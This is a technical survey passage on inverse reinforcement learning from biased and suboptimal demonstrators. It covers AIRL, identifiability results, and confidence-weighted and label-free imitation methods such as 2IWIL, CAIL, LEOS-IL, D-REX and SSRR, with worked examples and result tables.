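Chan and colleagues simulated biased people to find out how large the errors are in less contrived cases. They could not have measured the error directly in real people, whose true rewards are unknown. They generated 20 random environments with ten states and two actions, in which each action led to one of two random next states. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 combinations. The program observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact probability of each combination. They measured error by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true combination. Assigning equal probability to all 64 combinations gives a log loss of 4.16.

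In the first set of tests, the program was given the person's planner. The tests covered eight kinds of departure from rationality: Boltzmann noise, illusion of control (overestimating or underestimating one's control), optimism or pessimism, distorted gains and losses, attention to the single best moment, hyperbolic discounting, and two forms of short-sightedness. All except distorted gains and losses had at least one setting that revealed the reward better than perfectly rational behaviour did. With 30 steps, optimism was the most informative, followed by underestimating one's control, and then Boltzmann noise at a temperature of 0.1. The comparison used the best setting for each bias, so it shows only that a bias can help. Many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

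A bias helps reward inference when it makes the expert's behaviour depend more on the reward. In a simulated driving task with four possible rewards, Chan and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the driver planned. They also used a second method that returns a single estimate of the reward, and measured how closely the estimate's direction matched the true reward's, with 1 as a perfect match.

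| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Match with true reward | Normalised return from optimising the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The program learned almost nothing about the reward from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. Its log loss was close to 1.386, which is what guessing evenly among the four rewards gives. That driver merged between two other cars whatever the reward was, while the more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when the reward put enough weight on speed.

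In the second set of tests, the program assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational, with a temperature of 0.1. This wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did. In some cases the result was worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the uniform prior, because the program became confident in a wrong reward. Chan and colleagues plot the size of this loss but do not tabulate it. In their grid-world example, a person who sees at most four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because the larger one is out of view. The program concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

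A roughly correct model of the expert recovered much of the loss. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So did assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as steep discounting when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

### The case for the standard model as a default

The strongest argument for assuming a noisy expert is that the strictly optimal model is worse, because it tolerates no error and ignores how often someone chooses each action. Chan and colleagues prove that in some single-choice problems, a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities reveal the reward completely, while a rational person's choices reveal nothing about it. For example, if A is always better than B by an unknown amount, a rational person always takes A, but a noisy person takes A more often when the difference is larger.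 A soft-optimal expert behaves the same as a Boltzmann-rational person in a single choice, so this argument also supports AIRL's model.

Many of the weaknesses would remain under a more realistic planner. The results on wrong discounts apply to any planner that shaping does not affect, which should include most planners with exponential discounting. The results on wrong dynamics apply to an even wider class. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also proves that a continuous planner whose policies do not depend on the scale of the reward must return the same policy for every reward. Shrinking a reward towards zero does not change such a planner's policy, so by continuity that policy must equal the one for a reward of zero. Nearly any useful continuous planner therefore needs someone to set something like a temperature.

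Villin and colleagues give a more positive guarantee for an expert that is not soft-optimal for the true reward but is soft-optimal for a single nearby reward in every available environment. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the expert performs, up to a constant factor and the usual error from limited data. This supports the standard model for a skilled expert with slightly wrong priorities, but it does not cover the short-sighted expert, whose apparent reward can be far from the true one.

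The maximum-causal-entropy model is therefore a reasonable default when the demonstrator is skilled, the noise is low and nobody knows of a particular bias. If there is good reason to expect a specific bias, Chan and colleagues' results favour modelling it, even if only roughly.

All of this evidence applies to AIRL only by inference. The theorems in both of Skalse and Abate's papers assume finitely many states and actions, an exactly known expert policy and an algorithm that fits it perfectly. Villin and colleagues allow for limited data, but their method fits a linear reward without a discriminator. Chan and colleagues used exact inference in the small environments and approximations in the driving task, and their noisy planner was Boltzmann-rational, not soft-optimal. The negative results carry over to AIRL more easily than the guarantees. If two rewards lead to the same policy, a discriminator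 trained on that policy's behaviour cannot distinguish them, although AIRL's restrictions on the reward may exclude one of them. The guarantees also require AIRL to reach an exact fit, which a neural network trained on limited demonstrations may never do.

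## Weighting demonstrations by labelled quality

The maximum-causal-entropy model describes a single expert, but data sets often combine recordings from many demonstrators of different skill. AIRL then fits one reward to everyone's behaviour. If someone labels the good demonstrations, training can give them more weight.

### A mixture of good and poor demonstrators

Suppose good and poor drivers reach a fork equally often. The good drivers always go left, the poor drivers always go right, and 60% of the recordings come from good drivers. GAIL matches the occupancy measure of the whole data set, so its policy goes left 60% of the time.

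AIRL's f ends up as the logarithm of the recorded choice probabilities, which is −0.51 for left and −0.92 for right, a gap of log 1.5 = 0.41. Applied papers still interpret f as the advantage of an action under the optimal policy, as *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) does. That interpretation implies an expert who slightly prefers left and often chooses right by mistake, which describes no driver in the data.

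A policy trained on this reward alone still goes left every time. But the size of the preference matters once a fixed penalty is added, as it does when the temperature is wrong. If the left road has a toll and an engineer adds a penalty of 1 for paying it, the policy goes right. A soft-optimal driver at temperature 1 who went left even 99% of the time would value left 4.6 more than right, so they would still pay the toll.

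The direction of the preference depends on the mix of good and poor drivers in the data. If only 40% of the recordings came from good drivers, the gap would be −0.41 and the policy would always go right. The direction also depends on how often each kind of driver reaches the fork. If good drivers in the original mix reached it half as often as poor ones, they would make only 43% of the choices recorded there, and the gap would be −0.29.

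Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, measured how much mixing good and poor demonstrations hurts GAIL. They took recordings from a fully trained policy and from an early checkpoint of the same training run, in equal amounts overall. They then trained GAIL once on all the recordings and once on only those from the fully trained policy.

| Task | Poor policy | Good policy | GAIL on all data | GAIL on the good half |
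|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 1,387 | 5,660 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 3,036 | 9,278 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 77 | 294 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 949 | 3,703 |

A perfect copy of the mixture would score roughly halfway between the two policies, or about 4,000 on Ant. GAIL scored far below that on every task, so it must also have copied the mixture badly. The last column shows how much perfectly accurate quality labels would have helped.

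### Confidence as a probability

In *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019) proposed asking people to label the quality of some of the demonstrations. They argue that judging a performance is easier than giving one. For example, a basketball fan can often recognise a good play without being able to make it.

Write x for a state-action pair and p(x) for its share of the recordings. The recordings are a mixture:

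p(x) = α p_good(x) + (1 − α) p_poor(x)

Here α is the fraction of pairs that come from good demonstrators. The confidence r(x), which is not a reward despite the letter, is the probability that a good demonstrator produced the pair x. By Bayes' rule it equals α p_good(x)/p(x), and rearranging gives

p_good(x) = r(x) p(x) / α

To imitate only the good demonstrators, a program can therefore use all the recordings and weight each pair by r(x)/α. The average confidence over the recordings is an estimate of α.

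At the fork, the true confidences are 1 for left and 0 for right, so weighting by them leaves only demonstrations that go left. A human labeller might be less sure and give 0.9 and 0.1. The weights are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for left and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for right. A policy that matches the weighted data goes left 93% of the time, and AIRL's score gap rises from 0.41 to log(0.54/0.04) = 2.60.

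The recorded behaviour contributes log 1.5 = 0.41 of that gap, and the labels contribute log 9 = 2.20. In general, if r̄(s) is the average confidence of the recorded choices in state s, AIRL trained on weighted data ends with

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log r(s,a) − log r̄(s)

The table shows the effect of other labels on the same recordings.

| Confidence for left | Confidence for right | Copy goes left | Score gap |
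|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 39% | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 78% | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 93% | 2.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 5.00 |

The labels set the size of the learned preference. Two people who both think that good drivers go left might write 0.9 and 0.99, and the second person's labels give a preference nearly twice as strong. Both numbers express confidence about who made the choice, not how much better the left road is. The difference hardly matters for imitation, since the learned policies go left 93% and 99% of the time, but it matters a great deal when weighing the learned reward against a toll.

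### Two methods for partly labelled data

Labelling every pair would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues assume that most pairs have no label. Their first method, two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL), predicts the missing labels:

1. Train a classifier to predict confidence from a state and an action.
2. Use it to fill in the confidence of every unlabelled pair.
3. Run GAIL with each demonstrated pair weighted by r(x)/α.

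The classifier can learn from the unlabelled pairs too. Let ℓ_good and ℓ_poor be its loss on a pair if the pair's true class is good or poor. For a labelled pair, the expected loss is

r ℓ_good + (1 − r) ℓ_poor = ℓ_poor + r(ℓ_good − ℓ_poor)

The first term on the right does not contain r, so the program can average it over all the recordings. Only the second term needs labels. Using more data for the first term makes the loss estimate less noisy without biasing it.

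In the third step, the discriminator maximises

E_π[log(1 − D(x))] + E_p[(r(x)/α) log D(x)]

which is GAIL's usual objective with p_good in place of the whole mixture. The same weights work in AIRL's discriminator. If the predicted confidences are wrong, however, the error passes into the imitation step.

The second method, IC-GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning with imperfect demonstration and confidence), does without the classifier. Instead of removing poor behaviour from the demonstrations, it adds poor behaviour to the learner's side of the comparison. The discriminator compares the recordings p with the mixture

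p′(x) = α p_π(x) + (1 − α) p_poor(x)

where p_π is the learner's own distribution of pairs. Both sides contain the same amount of poor behaviour, so they can be equal only if p_π = p_good. The program has no separate sample of poor behaviour, but Bayes' rule gives (1 − α) p_poor(x) = (1 − r(x)) p(x), so it can weight the labelled pairs by 1 − r(x). The discriminator then maximises

E_p[log D(x)] + α E_π[log(1 − D(x))] + E_labelled[(1 − r(x)) log(1 − D(x))]

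With unlimited data and labels of 0.9 and 0.1, both methods produce a policy that goes left 93% of the time at the fork. IC-GAIL is harder to combine with AIRL because AIRL's discriminator formula needs the probability of everything on the learner's side, and a program can compute that for its own policy but not for the poor demonstrators.

IC-GAIL also learns slowly when good demonstrations are rare, because the learner's behaviour then makes up only a small part of p′ and the discriminator's reward is nearly constant. Wu and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the learner's share of p′, which would otherwise equal α. They used a minimum of 0.7 in their experiments, where α was about a third.

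That is a large change. If a third of the recorded pairs are good and the learner makes up 70% of p′, the two sides match when 48% of the learner's behaviour is good and the rest is poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the objective, but report that IC-GAIL still reached near-optimal policies on four of their five tasks. Their proof that matching recovers the good policy doesn't cover those results, because it assumes the true α.

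### The 2019 experiments

The five tasks used the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Ant, Swimmer and Hopper. For each task, an optimal policy and two partly trained ones supplied equal numbers of pairs. The data sets ranged from 20 pairs for Hopper to 2,500 for HalfCheetah. Instead of people, a classifier trained beforehand on the demonstration data labelled 20% of the pairs.

Wu and colleagues plotted returns on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the optimal one. GAIL with weights, trained only on the labelled fifth of the demonstrations, scored about 0.2 on Walker2d (a return of about 740, against 3,694 for the optimal policy) and at least 0.4 on the other tasks. The two new methods, 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, did much better by also using the unlabelled pairs, though the gain was smaller on Walker2d. Plain GAIL, trained on the same demonstrations without the confidence scores, fell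 well short of both new methods. 2IWIL learned faster, but IC-GAIL tended to reach a higher final return.

They also added random noise to the confidences on Ant and found that both methods still worked well, which they take as a sign that the methods would tolerate human labellers' errors. But the noise averaged zero and the objectives are linear in r, so such errors tend to cancel over many pairs, whereas systematic errors do not. If every labeller at the fork avoided confidences more extreme than 0.7 and 0.3, the score gap would be 1.25 however many labels they supplied. The experiments also measured only the policies' returns, which are a poor guide to the size of a learned preference.

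Later users of these methods have had to find their own source of confidences. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence labels, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward as the confidence for 20% of the demonstrations. This is convenient in a benchmark, where the reward is known, but people with real demonstrators usually turn to IRL because they don't know the reward.

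*Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) describes weighting pairs, whole trajectories or segments as a standard way to handle flawed demonstrations. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) weight the discriminator's demonstration term by whether the robot seems physically able to make the movement, rather than by skill.

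### Learning the weights from rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to give a probability. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, use such judgements to learn the weights. In their main experiments, the outside information is a ranking of 5% of the trajectories by true return, or ten trajectories out of 200. Their method, CAIL, starts with a weight for every demonstrated pair and trains AIRL on the weighted data. Each round has three steps:

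1. Take a trial step of AIRL training with the current weights.
2. Use the resulting reward to compute the return of each ranked trajectory, and adjust the weights to reduce disagreements with the ranking.
3. Go back to the parameters from before the trial step, and take a real step with the new weights.

The inner loss is AIRL's loss. The outer loss measures disagreement with the ranking. For each pair of trajectories, it is zero if their learned returns put them in the right order and otherwise equals the difference between those returns, apart from a tiny smoothed region near zero. CAIL needs AIRL or a similar method for the inner loss because a plain imitator has no reward with which to rank trajectories.

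Zhang and colleagues prove that the outer loss never rises, provided the learning rate is small enough and each AIRL step also points in a direction that lowers the outer loss. The result depends heavily on the second condition, which AIRL's loss does not guarantee.

A ranking corrects the direction of a preference but gives little information about its size. At the fork with 60% good drivers, AIRL already scores left 0.41 above right, so a ranking that puts left first gives no reason to change the gap. If only 40% of the drivers were good, the ranking would raise the gap from −0.41 only until it passed zero.

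The same happens with the short-sighted expert in the X–Y–Z problem, who went to the distant prize Z only 29% of the time. The learned return for the route to Z was 0.9 lower than for the route to X, while the true return was 1.53 higher. Ranking a trip to Z above a trip to X pushes CAIL to increase the weight on trips to Z until they count about 2.5 times as much as trips to X. The learned reward then barely favours Z, and a policy that maximises it makes the right choice in that layout. Recovering the true difference would take a weight ratio of about 11, and the ranking doesn't push the weights that far.

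Zhang and colleagues tested CAIL on two simulated robots, Reacher and Ant, and on a simulated and a real robot arm that had to move a bottle past an obstacle. The demonstrations for Reacher and Ant came in equal parts from five policies of varying quality, one of them optimal. The experimenters made the demonstrations for the arms by hand, and these ranged from nearly optimal to failed. The table gives average returns.

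| Method | Reacher | Ant | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL | −7.8 | 3,826 | −63 | −34 |
| 2IWIL, built on AIRL | −23.1 | 3,474 | −121 | −52 |
| AIRL | −25.9 | 3,016 | −237 | −598 |
| IC-GAIL | −55.4 | 1,526 | −350 | −550 |
| GAIL | −60.9 | 998 | −528 | −533 |
| Best available policy | −4.3 | 4,787 | −35 | −31 |

CAIL had the highest average on every task, although its lead over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on Ant or the simulated arm. On the real arm, CAIL delivered the bottle in all 100 trials, while AIRL succeeded in 33.

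The comparison puts 2IWIL and IC-GAIL at a disadvantage, because they need probabilities and Zhang and colleagues had only rankings. They assigned evenly spaced confidences from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst. In a separate test on Reacher, more of these labels did not help 2IWIL much. It scored −23.3 with 5% of the trajectories labelled and −25.2 with all of them labelled. CAIL scored −8.0 with one comparison between two trajectories and −7.8 with a full ranking. Reacher may be an easy case, because its poor demonstrators spin around without reaching the target, so one comparison may be enough to identify them.

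Another test used Ant without the optimal demonstrations. AIRL's return rose at first and then fell to the average of the remaining demonstrations, as it should if AIRL matches the whole mixture. CAIL did significantly better than every other method. Weighting can therefore help even when no demonstrator is optimal, as long as some do parts of the task well.

### Confidence carried over from another environment

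Confidence labels may be easier to get in one environment than in another. An engineer might have them for a simulated robot but have only unlabelled demonstrations from the real one. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer* (Cao, Wang and Sadigh, 2022) trains a confidence predictor in a labelled source environment and adapts it to a target environment that has no labels.

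The two environments can have different states and actions, such as arms with different numbers of joints, but states in one must have counterparts in the other. For every action in one, some action in the other must also lead from the counterpart state to the counterpart outcome. The outside information is therefore the source labels and the assumption that the environments correspond in this way.

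The method has three stages:

1. Train an encoder that turns each source pair into a list of numbers, and a decoder that predicts the pair's confidence from that list.
2. Keep both fixed and train a second encoder for target pairs, until discriminators can't tell encoded target demonstrations from encoded source demonstrations.
3. Pass the target pairs through the second encoder and the original decoder, and use the predicted confidences as weights in imitation learning.

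Matching single pairs could match the wrong ones, so the discriminators also compare short sequences. In Cao and colleagues' example, two robots make a burger. A program that compares one step at a time might match placing the bottom bun with placing the lettuce, but the order of the steps helps to tell them apart. Additional discriminators compare the predicted confidences.

The table compares the transferred confidences with plain GAIL and with the true target confidences. The Reacher and Ant rows give average returns, and the arm rows give success rates at reaching the centre of a plate.

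| Source → target | GAIL | Transferred confidence | True confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-joint → two-joint Reacher | −47.1 | −39.5 | −28.7 |
| Four-legged → five-legged Ant | 508 | 1,556 | 1,623 |
| Seven-joint → five-joint arm, good and slow demonstrations | 43% | 93% | 100% |
| Seven-joint → five-joint arm, good, imprecise and colliding demonstrations | 21% | 52% | 60% |

Transfer achieved most of the improvement that true confidences would have given on Ant and both arm tasks, but less than half of it on Reacher. The task in the last row was harder partly because its state contained only joint positions, velocities and torques. The state for the task in the row above included the position of the arm's tip, which means the same thing on both arms.

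Matching the two sets of demonstrations also tends to make the target demonstrators look about as skilled as the source demonstrators. Suppose 60% of the source drivers at the fork are good and go left, while 60% of the target drivers are poor and go right. If the program had only frequencies to compare, it would match the two majorities and give the poor drivers high confidence. Longer sequences may prevent this by providing other clues.

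Cao and colleagues tested a milder version of the problem by changing the mix of source demonstrations while keeping the target demonstrations fixed. As the two mixes grew further apart, the return on Ant fell from 1,525 to 1,346, and on Reacher from −36.7 to −39.5.

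## Estimating demonstration quality without labels

At the fork, 60% of the recorded drivers turn left and 40% turn right, and the recordings would look the same whether the left-turners were the good drivers or the poor ones. A method without labels can therefore tell them apart only by assuming something about how good and poor behaviour differ.

### Most demonstrations are good

The simplest assumption is that most of the demonstrated behaviour is good. *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama, 2020) introduces RIL-Co, a method based on this assumption. Like IC-GAIL, RIL-Co adds poor behaviour to the learner's side of the comparison, but in RIL-Co it makes up half of the mixture. To find poor behaviour without labels, RIL-Co splits the demonstrations between two classifiers. Each classifier picks out the state-action pairs in its half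 that look least expert, and the other trains on them as examples of poor behaviour.

The classifiers use a symmetric loss, meaning that ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) is the same for every score g. Let α be the good share of the recordings and κ the good share of the learner's behaviour. The learner's side of the comparison is then κ/2 good. Because the loss is symmetric, whatever the two sides have in common cancels, and the total loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of

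(α − κ/2) × (E_good[ℓ(g)] − E_poor[ℓ(g)])

If the first factor is positive, minimising the loss gives good behaviour high scores and poor behaviour low ones. κ rises towards 1 as the learner improves, so the factor is guaranteed to stay positive only if α is at least one half. If only 10% of the data is good, the sign flips once a fifth of the learner's behaviour is good, and the classifier then learns to score poor behaviour higher. The proof also assumes that the sample of poor behaviour is a true one and that the learner's behaviour is always a mixture of the good and poor demonstrators' behaviour.

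In tests on four simulated robots, the good demonstrations came from the best of six saved policies and the poor ones from the other five. RIL-Co did better than GAIL and the other methods when between about 20% and 43% of the demonstrations were poor. When all the demonstrations were good, GAIL tended to do better.

### The untrained learner resembles the poor demonstrators

Wang, Du and Xu (2023), in *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use the learner itself as the example of poor behaviour. Early in training the learner is clumsy, so the demonstrations that resemble it are probably the poor ones. Their method, UID, subtracts the learner's behaviour from the recordings and treats the remainder as the positive class. With β as the share to subtract, usually 0.7, the best discriminator is

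D = 1 − β ρ_π/ρ_E

wherever this is positive. Suppose that 40% of the drivers are good and turn left, and that the learner starts by turning right 90% of the time. UID's reward, −log(1 − D), is then 1.74 for left and zero for right. GAIL's rewards are 1.61 and 0.51, so UID favours the good minority more strongly. But if the learner starts by choosing evenly, UID's rewards are 0.13 for left and 0.54 for right, which favours the poor majority.

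The advantage is also temporary. Wang and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its optimum only when the learner matches all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. They say the learner learns from the good demonstrations first and the rest later, and in their experiments the discriminator's accuracy on good demonstrations fell during training.

UID still outperformed GAIL on the simulated Ant as the share of good demonstrations fell from a half to a sixth. Its advantage was statistically significant in four of six comparisons across three robots and two kinds of poor data. UID also did best of five methods in a test with ten human demonstrations of fitting a nut onto a peg, three of which Wang and colleagues counted as optimal.

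### Poor demonstrators are noisier

Other methods use the record of who gave each demonstration. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) assumes that every demonstrator intends the optimal action but executes it with some error. It models the error as Gaussian noise around the intended action, and learns a noise level for each demonstrator together with a maximum-entropy reward. When a demonstrator's noise level is low, VILD infers an intended action close to the recorded one, and as the noise level rises, it relies more on the learned reward.

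On HalfCheetah, with ten demonstrators whose errors really were Gaussian, the version of VILD that samples careful demonstrators more often scored 4,559, while AIRL scored 341 and GAIL 551. It also did well when the noise varied with time and the size of the movement, as noise does in human motor control. On Humanoid with Gaussian noise, however, it scored 3,781, against 4,274 for AIRL.

VILD depends on poor behaviour being erratic. In the RIL-Co experiments, Tangkaratt and colleagues took the poor data from partly trained policies and found that VILD performed badly with as little as 10% poor data. A partly trained policy can make the same mistake every time, and VILD is not designed to treat a consistent mistake as noise. VILD's performance recovered when they replaced the poor data with data containing Gaussian errors.

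### Demonstrators differ in their share of good behaviour

Pan and colleagues drop the assumptions of a good majority and Gaussian noise in their method, LEOS-IL. It models every demonstrator as a mixture of the same two policies, one optimal and one suboptimal. A fraction αᵢ of demonstrator i's recorded pairs comes from the optimal policy and the rest from the suboptimal one, and only this fraction varies between demonstrators.

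Under this model, guessing who produced a pair reveals its quality. Suppose two people contribute equally, with good shares of 90% and 10%. A good pair then comes from the first person 90% of the time and a poor pair only 10% of the time. In general, if x is the probability that a pair is good, judged as if good and poor pairs were equally common, then

P(demonstrator i | pair) ∝ μᵢ [αᵢx + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − x)]

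where μᵢ is the share of the data that demonstrator i supplied. A program that knows the fractions αᵢ can train a classifier on the demonstrators' identities, which are in the data, and read x from it. If all the fractions are equal, identity carries no information about quality.

The first stage estimates x and the fractions together, using only the recordings:

1. Start with random fractions between 0.1 and 0.9.
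2. Train the quality score x so that the formula predicts who produced each pair.
3. Set each αᵢ to the proportion of that person's pairs with a score above 0.5, and return to step 2.

If the estimated fractions end up nearly equal, the program starts again from new random values.

Replacing every x by 1 − x and every αᵢ by 1 − αᵢ leaves the formula unchanged, so the first stage can separate two kinds of behaviour but can't be used to determine which is good. LEOS-IL therefore has an expert check a few pairs and swaps the labels if most are wrong. Pan and colleagues used five checks and found that one worked about as well.

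The second stage trains the learner's policy in the environment, with −log(1 − x) as the reward. The score keeps training because it has not yet been trained on the learner's behaviour. It continues to predict identities, learns to give the learner's pairs low scores, and trains on blends of those pairs with the demonstrations that currently score highest. After each round, the program reselects the top-scoring fraction k of the demonstrations. It stops reselecting once the set is stable, because a skilled learner's pairs resemble good demonstrations and would corrupt the labels.

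Pan and colleagues tested the method with six simulated demonstrators, each supplying 5,000 pairs drawn from a fully trained policy and an early checkpoint. The share of pairs from the fully trained policy ranged from 10% to 90% across demonstrators in one test (50% on average) and from 5% to 15% in the other (10% on average). The table gives average returns, with RIL-Co as the robust baseline.

| Task | GAIL, 50% good | RIL-Co, 50% good | LEOS-IL, 50% good | GAIL, 10% good | RIL-Co, 10% good | LEOS-IL, 10% good |
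|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,387 | 102 | 6,085 | 1,440 | 2 | 5,932 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,036 | 1,632 | 8,751 | 3,163 | 964 | 7,335 |
| Swimmer | 77 | 29 | 305 | 37 | 45 | 195 |
| Walker2d | 949 | 1,187 | 3,959 | 738 | 1,140 | 2,962 |

They attribute GAIL's low scores to its treating every demonstration as optimal. They say RIL-Co fails because its classifier no longer separates good from poor behaviour when at least half the data is poor, and its early labelling errors then reinforce themselves. The factor α − κ/2 fits this explanation. When exactly half the data is good, the factor shrinks to zero just as the learner becomes good, and when only a tenth is good, it changes sign much earlier.

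LEOS-IL recovers the good demonstrators' behaviour from the mixture, but on every task it scored below the policy that produced the good data.

The second stage mattered most when good data was rare. On Walker2d with 10% good data, only 43% of the pairs that the first stage labelled good were actually good, and relabelling raised this to 92%. The result also depended on k, which Pan and colleagues set to the true average share of good data. On Ant with 10% good data, raising k to 20% cut the return from 5,932 to 1,757, while lowering k to 5% only cut it to 5,888. A low guess for k is therefore safer than a high one when the true share is unknown.

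These experiments matched the model exactly, with one good policy and one poor policy mixed in different proportions. Real people also differ in style. If two equally skilled drivers prefer different lanes, a classifier that predicts who is driving will separate the lanes, and the expert's check will label one lane good and the other poor.

### Outside judgement in words

Some methods use much more outside judgement than a single check. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-designed generator for each task to turn features such as the distance to an object into short written comments. The comments cover progress, whether the action is good, and how to correct the movement. A language model learns to predict the comments from states and actions, then helps to train a policy offline by behavioural cloning or a similar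 method. The method does not learn an adversarial reward.

The main tests also used a separate set of expert demonstrations. Yang and colleagues ran another test without these, keeping only stretches of behaviour with several positive comments in a row. On a task of putting a lid on a box, 33% of the kept samples came from the expert when the filter required two positive comments in a row, and 87% did when it required ten.

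The cloned policy did better with accurate comments. In the main tests on the same task, it succeeded 80% of the time with correct comments, 56% with shuffled comments, and 55% with comments from o4-mini, a general-purpose model that agreed with the generator on only 19% of the movement advice. A task-specific generator can identify a mistake that all the demonstrators make, which their behaviour alone cannot reveal. But the policy still learns from recorded actions, so the recordings must contain better actions to copy.

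### Ranking by added noise

The methods above choose among recorded behaviours. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, instead make the demonstrations worse on purpose and learn from the trend. Their method, D-REX, has four steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy.
2. Run the clone with increasing amounts of noise, replacing some of its actions with random ones.
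3. Learn a reward that gives the less noisy trajectories higher totals.
4. Train a new policy on that reward.

D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random and that noise makes behaviour worse, but it does not require any demonstration to be good.

Suppose a timid driver travels at 50 km/h, and noise lowers the speed. A reward that rises with speed explains the ranking, and a policy that maximises it drives faster than the driver did. AIRL would instead fit a reward under which driving at 50 is the most likely behaviour. If the true reward peaks at 60 km/h, a policy that drives slightly above 50 does better than every demonstration. But the data contain no speeds above 50, so the learned reward may keep rising past 60, and a policy that drives at 100 may do worse than the timid driver.

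Brown and colleagues give a condition that guarantees an improvement. Let J be the true expected return, and suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features whose weights have absolute values adding up to at most 1. The new policy beats the demonstrations if

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

Here ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any discounted feature total between the best policy and the new one. With a discount of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per state, the condition holds only if the demonstrations fall short of the best return by more than 2, so poor demonstrators are easier to beat. The condition also requires an accurate reward in states that no demonstrator reached, which nobody can check from the demonstrations.

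On eight of nine tasks, the best of three D-REX training runs beat the best demonstration. D-REX scored 973 against 188 on HalfCheetah and 95 against 59 on the game Breakout. The exception was Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. On Q\*bert it scored 22,544 against 850, but by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Because clumsy play often ends a game early, Brown and colleagues also trained a policy on a survival bonus of 1 per time step. D-REX beat this policy on every game except Pong.

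### Starting from AIRL's reward

D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020) prove that with one trajectory at each of three noise levels, D-REX's loss puts the middle trajectory's reward exactly halfway between the other two. If the other two had 0% and 100% noise, the middle trajectory would get the same reward whether it had 1% or 50% noise.

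SSRR uses AIRL to estimate how fast performance falls as noise increases. It trains AIRL on the demonstrations, adds noise to the resulting policy and scores the noisy trajectories with AIRL's reward. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the scores and trains a new reward so that each trajectory's total matches the curve. Curves of this shape fitted the true scores closely on ten games and robot tasks.

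AIRL's reward is least reliable for clumsy behaviour, which the discriminator has not seen recently. Chen and colleagues therefore also add noise to the learner while AIRL trains. On Ant, this raised the correlation between SSRR's reward and the true one from 0.62 to 0.97. On Hopper, SSRR reached 0.94 with this data. But both SSRR and D-REX had correlations near zero there when the noisy trajectories came from a cloned policy, so the assumption about noise is of little use if the starting policy is poor.

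Policies trained on SSRR's rewards scored 2.6 to 3.4 times the demonstrations' average on three simulated robots. For these runs, Chen and colleagues made five attempts at learning the reward and picked the result that correlated best with the true reward, which a user without the true reward could not do. They also used SSRR to teach a robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five hand-guided demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75% of attempts, against 20% for AIRL, and its successful returns were 32% faster than the demonstrated ones.

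### A bias that every demonstrator shares

Weighting demonstrators can't remove a bias they all share. If every driver turns right at a fork, every set of weights produces a policy that turns right. Favouring the more consistent demonstrators can even strengthen the bias. In the X–Y–Z problem, a short-sighted expert at temperature 1 heads for the better, distant prize Z 29% of the time. At temperature 0.5, where the expert is more consistent, this falls to 14%, so a method that favours consistent demonstrators learns a stronger preference for the wrong prize.

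Weighting individual trips can do better, because some trips reach Z by accident. CAIL can increase their weight if someone ranks them above trips to X. The methods in this section have no such ranking, so they have to infer quality from behaviour that already contains the bias.

This limit also applies to D-REX and SSRR, even though they can outperform every demonstrator. Random choices reach Z 50% of the time, more often than the short-sighted expert does, so adding noise to a clone of the expert raises its average return from 1.34 towards 1.67. D-REX ranks the noisier trips lower and so learns that Z is worse than X. SSRR makes the same mistake because AIRL's reward is already higher for X, and the trips' scores under that reward fall as noise sends more of them to Z.

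Requiring demonstrators to be better than random overall would not prevent this. If the demonstrators also had to keep the car on the road, noise would cause crashes and lower the total return. The ranking would then correctly favour careful steering, but it could still count against Z, because the noisier trips that stayed on the road would reach Z more often.

Noise ranking can correct a shared bias that only keeps demonstrators from going far enough in the right direction, as with the timid driver. Another example is the expert who wrongly believes that the road from Y reaches Z only half the time, but still heads for Z on 58% of trips. Noise lowers that share towards 50%, so the ranking favours Z, and a policy that maximises the learned reward always goes there.

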